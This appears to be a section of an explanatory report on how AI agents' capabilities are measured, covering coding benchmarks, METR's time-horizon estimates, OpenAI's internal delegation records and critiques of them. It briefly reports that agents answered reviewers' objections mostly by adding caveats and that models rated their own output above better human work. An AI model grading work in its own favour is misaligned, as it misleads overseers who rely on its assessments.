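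Even tasks in the same category, such as "new feature", can require different work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares the reference solutions for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, three of which are presented as tests of feature implementation. In FEA-Bench, the agent must add new functions or classes and is given their names. In FeatBench, it must change existing functions and is given no such hints. In FeatureBench, at least 100 lines of working code are removed, and the agent must restore the lost functionality.

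Shayanfar and colleagues measured how widely each change spread across a project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how much of the project depended on the affected code. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. A company could measure its own past changes in the same way and choose the benchmark that resembles them most, although this would not show whether the benchmark's requests were realistic.

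### One number for a whole system

A benchmark score also doesn't show which part of an agent succeeded or failed. In their June 2026 position paper, Gorinova and colleagues argue that the model is only one component, along with the instructions, the environment, the checks the agent uses to tell whether its work is acceptable, and the scaffold, which can change a score by more than 20 points.

The results on realistic requests may not hold for other scaffolds, because RealSWE and the JetBrains pilot both used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that works mainly through the command line. A product that makes the agent plan first or ask about the desired behaviour might lose fewer points on a short request, and a different scaffold might do worse, but neither study tested this.

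Gorinova and colleagues want anyone submitting a score to state the exact model, scaffold, environment and task version. They also want at least one comparison that keeps the model fixed and changes something else. Developers should also test components separately, for example by measuring how much a set of project instructions helps. If an agent failed at the billing task, its developers could then tell whether it lacked information about the accounting rules, ignored it or made a coding mistake.

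Gorinova and colleagues accept that users care whether the whole system works, and they want to keep overall scores alongside separate measurements of its parts, just as software developers test individual functions as well as the complete program. This would cost more, because every additional combination of model and scaffold needs another set of runs. They reply that even one additional measurement helps, and that choosing the wrong system because of a misleading score is also expensive. They work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that components other than the model matter, but the differences between scaffolds come from a public leaderboard.

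## Autumn 2026: longer test tasks and records of work inside AI companies

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and by early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. In November it published results on longer tasks, on which the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours. That month OpenAI also reported how often agents completed work assigned by its own researchers, and those figures suggest a time horizon of only about two hours.

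### Too few hard tasks

In January 2026, METR had released a new version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1, to try to measure stronger models. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which made METR's estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but the interval still ran from under three hours to just over twelve.

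METR's report on its work from December to February describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In January, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite could hardly distinguish between models at that level.

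The reason is that the result depends on a few tasks. Suppose a suite has five tasks of 16 to 32 hours, and a model solves three of them. One more success would raise its success rate on these tasks from 60% to 80%, and one fewer would lower it to 40%. A single task, whose length may be a guess, could move the estimated horizon from well above that range to below it.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this task suite. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to claims that the model had "broken" the chart. He pointed out that the suite had reached its limit only for measurements at a 50% success rate and still had plenty of room at 80%.

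This is a fair point, since the model's 80% horizon was only about four hours. But a few failures on very short tasks can distort the 80% figure, as METR's recalculation for Opus 4.6 showed, just as a shortage of long tasks distorts the 50% figure.

Timing people on long tasks also takes many hours of work. If METR had two people attempt each of 30 new tasks, and each attempt took 40 hours, the attempts would take 2,400 hours in total. That is nearly as long as all the human attempts METR used for its original suite, and many attempts at tasks this long fail.

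### Up to 27 hours on the new tasks

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with a longest horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

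That is about 110 days, roughly half the 207 days in METR's original paper. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR had already found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the new figure does not indicate a sudden acceleration.

The agreement is reassuring because a harder set of tasks could easily have produced a different trend. The 27-hour estimate is less certain than the trend. If the longest tasks would take people half as long as METR estimates, it falls to 13 or 14 hours. At the current rate of growth, models would make up that difference in 3.6 months, so the error would matter more for deciding what to delegate now than for forecasting several years ahead.

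Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Whether they keep that advantage may depend on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a separate METR study from July, which compared the cost of getting the same improvement from people and from agents. METR calls the budget at which the two cost the same the "expenditure horizon", and agents are cheaper only below it.

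The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best agent lost its advantage well before it reached the $10,000 limit.

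METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the study measures how much an agent gains from a larger budget, which a time horizon does not. An agent can complete many long tasks and still gain little from a larger budget if it runs out of good ideas.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Part of METR's November update covers tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

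METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Evidently a design can be above the bar without being one that METR's researchers would want to use.

METR's researchers design evaluations as part of their job, so they are well placed to judge the results. But a move from one grade to the next can't be converted into hours, and nobody knows whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the step from "borderline above" to a useful design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

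In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers at Princeton and their colleagues tested judgement on a larger scale. They asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions and write their own papers, which the original researchers reviewed. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not have found or memorised them.

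The authors rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never really changed course. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats to what they had already written. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

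Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The record of what the agents did is more informative than the two rejections. Most automatically graded tasks would not reveal an agent's habit of abandoning good ideas too early, because the tasks give the agent a goal.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports how often agents succeeded at requests from the company's researchers that were not designed as tests. An AI agent looked through records of the researchers' sessions and classified each task as a success or a failure where it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, which was also an estimate. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points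 based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the reported success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, so an agent can meet it without being able to finish such tasks by itself.

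In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents' success rate at completing tasks on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own examples with further figures from its report in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

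| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while some of the others are specific tasks. The table also doesn't adjust for the length of the jobs, so agents may do well at monitoring partly because it involves shorter ones. Still, the lowest rates are for building and changing software, the kind of work coding benchmarks are supposed to measure.

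### A rough horizon from two success rates

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two October figures into a time horizon. The result is only approximate, because two points are just enough to draw the curve and can't show whether it fits.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours, and the middle of the next band is 5.7 hours. The curve is a straight line in the logarithm of the odds:

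- At 2.8 hours, ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16.
- At 5.7 hours, ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62.

Doubling the length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.46. Dividing by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives a slope β of 0.66. The log-odds are zero at the 50% horizon, so

ln(h / 2.8) = −0.16 / 0.66

which gives an h of about 2.2 hours. For 80% success the log-odds must be 1.386. The task then has to be shorter by a factor of e^(1.386 / 0.66), or about 8, which gives 16 minutes.

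The 50% horizon is fairly stable because it lies within the two-to-four-hour band. The 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about a tenth as long as those that produced the data. If the success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

The same calculation for March shows how much the choice of success rate affects the trend:

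| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both rows come from the same four success rates. Agents improved greatly on the tasks OpenAI reported, but they improved more on the longer ones, so the fitted curve became flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter length, which cancels most of the gain. Only data on short tasks can show whether agents really improved so little on them.

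### Naam's argument against the trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam sees such records as proof that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly misrepresent what AI can do. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes, using a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model.

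Naam's 16 minutes matches the rough calculation above only by coincidence, because Naam had already raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with what METR's chart would predict. METR has not measured every recent model, so the prediction comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each increase of about five points on the index. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the one from company records for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google.

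Naam argues that contractors' lack of context can't explain gaps this large, because experts are at most about ten times as fast. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. On this account, benchmark makers have favoured neat tasks because those are the ones a program can grade.

A growing gap would be more damaging than a constant one, because even a constant hundredfold gap would push a forecast date back by fewer than seven doubling times.

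The predictions are one weak point. Naam's figures imply predicted 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, longer than the four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Part of the 33-fold gap may come from the conversion between the two scales. Using the four-hour figure would reduce the gap with OpenAI's records to 15-fold, though that figure is for an older model from a different company.

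### Does the comparison hold?

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose each day what to delegate to agents, and their choices change as agents improve. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and that 80% of the tasks researchers delegate are routine. The overall success rate is 50%. Agents then improve to 80% and 30%, and researchers respond by delegating a larger share of difficult tasks, so that only 40% of what they delegate is routine. The overall rate is still 50%, although agents got better at both kinds of task.

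At OpenAI, this effect could be strong. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once. Starting another agent takes little effort, so it can be worth giving it a task it will probably fail. The bias can also run the other way, because researchers may not delegate tasks they know agents can't do. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegated may explain part of the improvement it reports.

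Ambiguous requests are harder to classify. Naam adjusts for them, which makes sense for measuring how capable a model is. The unadjusted success rate is more useful to a manager who wants to know how often delegated work gets done, because that work includes unclear requests. Naam reports that the adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions.

The estimated times cause a different problem when they are noisy, because some tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band really take an hour and others take two days. This makes success rates in neighbouring bands more alike, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. If the slope were 0.86, as it is for o3 on METR's suite, instead of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, not 16.

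Mixing different kinds of work can also flatten the curve. If agents nearly always succeed at monitoring tasks of any length but often fail at even short tasks on the code that serves finished models, task length will seem to affect success less than it does within either kind of work. An 80% horizon for the whole company would then not describe either kind accurately.

METR's trend and OpenAI's records also cover different models. METR follows the best models available at each date, while OpenAI averages over the agents its researchers used each month. Google's chart covers only one period and can't show whether the gap is growing, so that claim depends on a few months of data from OpenAI.

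The most important difference may be whose time the estimates represent. METR's hours are for a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who knows the company's code, OpenAI's hours need to be converted before they are compared with METR's. In METR's small test on its own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours for a contractor, a range that includes METR's 27 hours.

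At 80% success, the same conversion turns 16 minutes into between 1 hour 20 minutes and just under five hours. Naam uses predictions of six to nine hours, so this removes much of the gap but not all of it. The conversion is also doubtful for short jobs at a company whose agents may already have good instructions and tools.

Naam is right that METR's chart doesn't show the length of task an agent can reliably finish at work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign than on METR's original ones. But the records don't refute the trend. At 50% success, the rough calculation gives a doubling time of five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months. It gives much slower growth at 80% success, but that result depends on estimates that small errors can change a great deal.

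A better test would give the same agents a fixed sample of real requests every few months and include how long those requests take people who do that work.

### Why the corrections can't be multiplied

Correcting METR's 27-hour figure one step at a time can bring it into line with Google's nine minutes, but this agreement may be misleading. The first step is to divide by 5 to 18 for context. In METR's study with maintainers, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 50 minutes to 8, which suggests dividing by about 6 for stricter grading. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which gives a third divisor. The result is between 2.5 and 13.5 minutes, a range that includes Google's figure.

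This calculation counts some failures twice. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 60 pass the tests, and maintainers accept 30 of those. Of the 30 passing changes they reject, 20 ignore a convention that any regular contributor would know. The calculation counts those 20 once as an effect of stricter grading and again as an effect of missing context. If the agent had known the conventions, maintainers would have rejected far fewer of its passing changes.

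Stricter grading also changes the human times. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to reach a passing score. If they also had to write documentation and satisfy a reviewer, they would need longer, and the same work would count as a longer task. Dividing the agent's horizon by 6 without changing the human times leaves out this effect.

The factor for reliability isn't constant either, because it depends on the slope of the curve, which varies with the tasks and the grading. In the rough calculation for OpenAI, the factor was about eight. Applying METR's factor to work records combines parts of two different curves.

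The three factors also come from different models and tasks. The context gap is based on four short jobs and may be a fixed delay, which would matter a lot for a ten-minute task but very little for a 27-hour one. The grading factor is based on small fixes and on models no newer than September 2025.

A study would work if it combined real tasks, times from people who know the project, and review by those who would have to use the result. Researchers could then fit the curve directly at 50% and 80% without any corrections.

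### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI came fairly close to such a test in November 2026, when Hong tried six models on the organisation's own work. The test did not produce a time horizon. People graded the results, and no model met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's own benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's grades on these tasks averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's. This gap matters for Naam's comparison, which uses the index to predict how well models should do at work.

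Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. A model can meet that standard and still fall short of an employee's, as METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The agents in the Princeton study had also failed to develop their better ideas.

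Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation with its own idea of good work, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the same models would satisfy a bank or a software company. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, a finding that matters well beyond Epoch. OpenAI, for example, relied on an AI agent to decide which of its researchers' tasks had succeeded. Looking for evidence of the actual outcome offers some protection against this kind of bias, but OpenAI's success rates would be more convincing if people had graded a sample of the same tasks.
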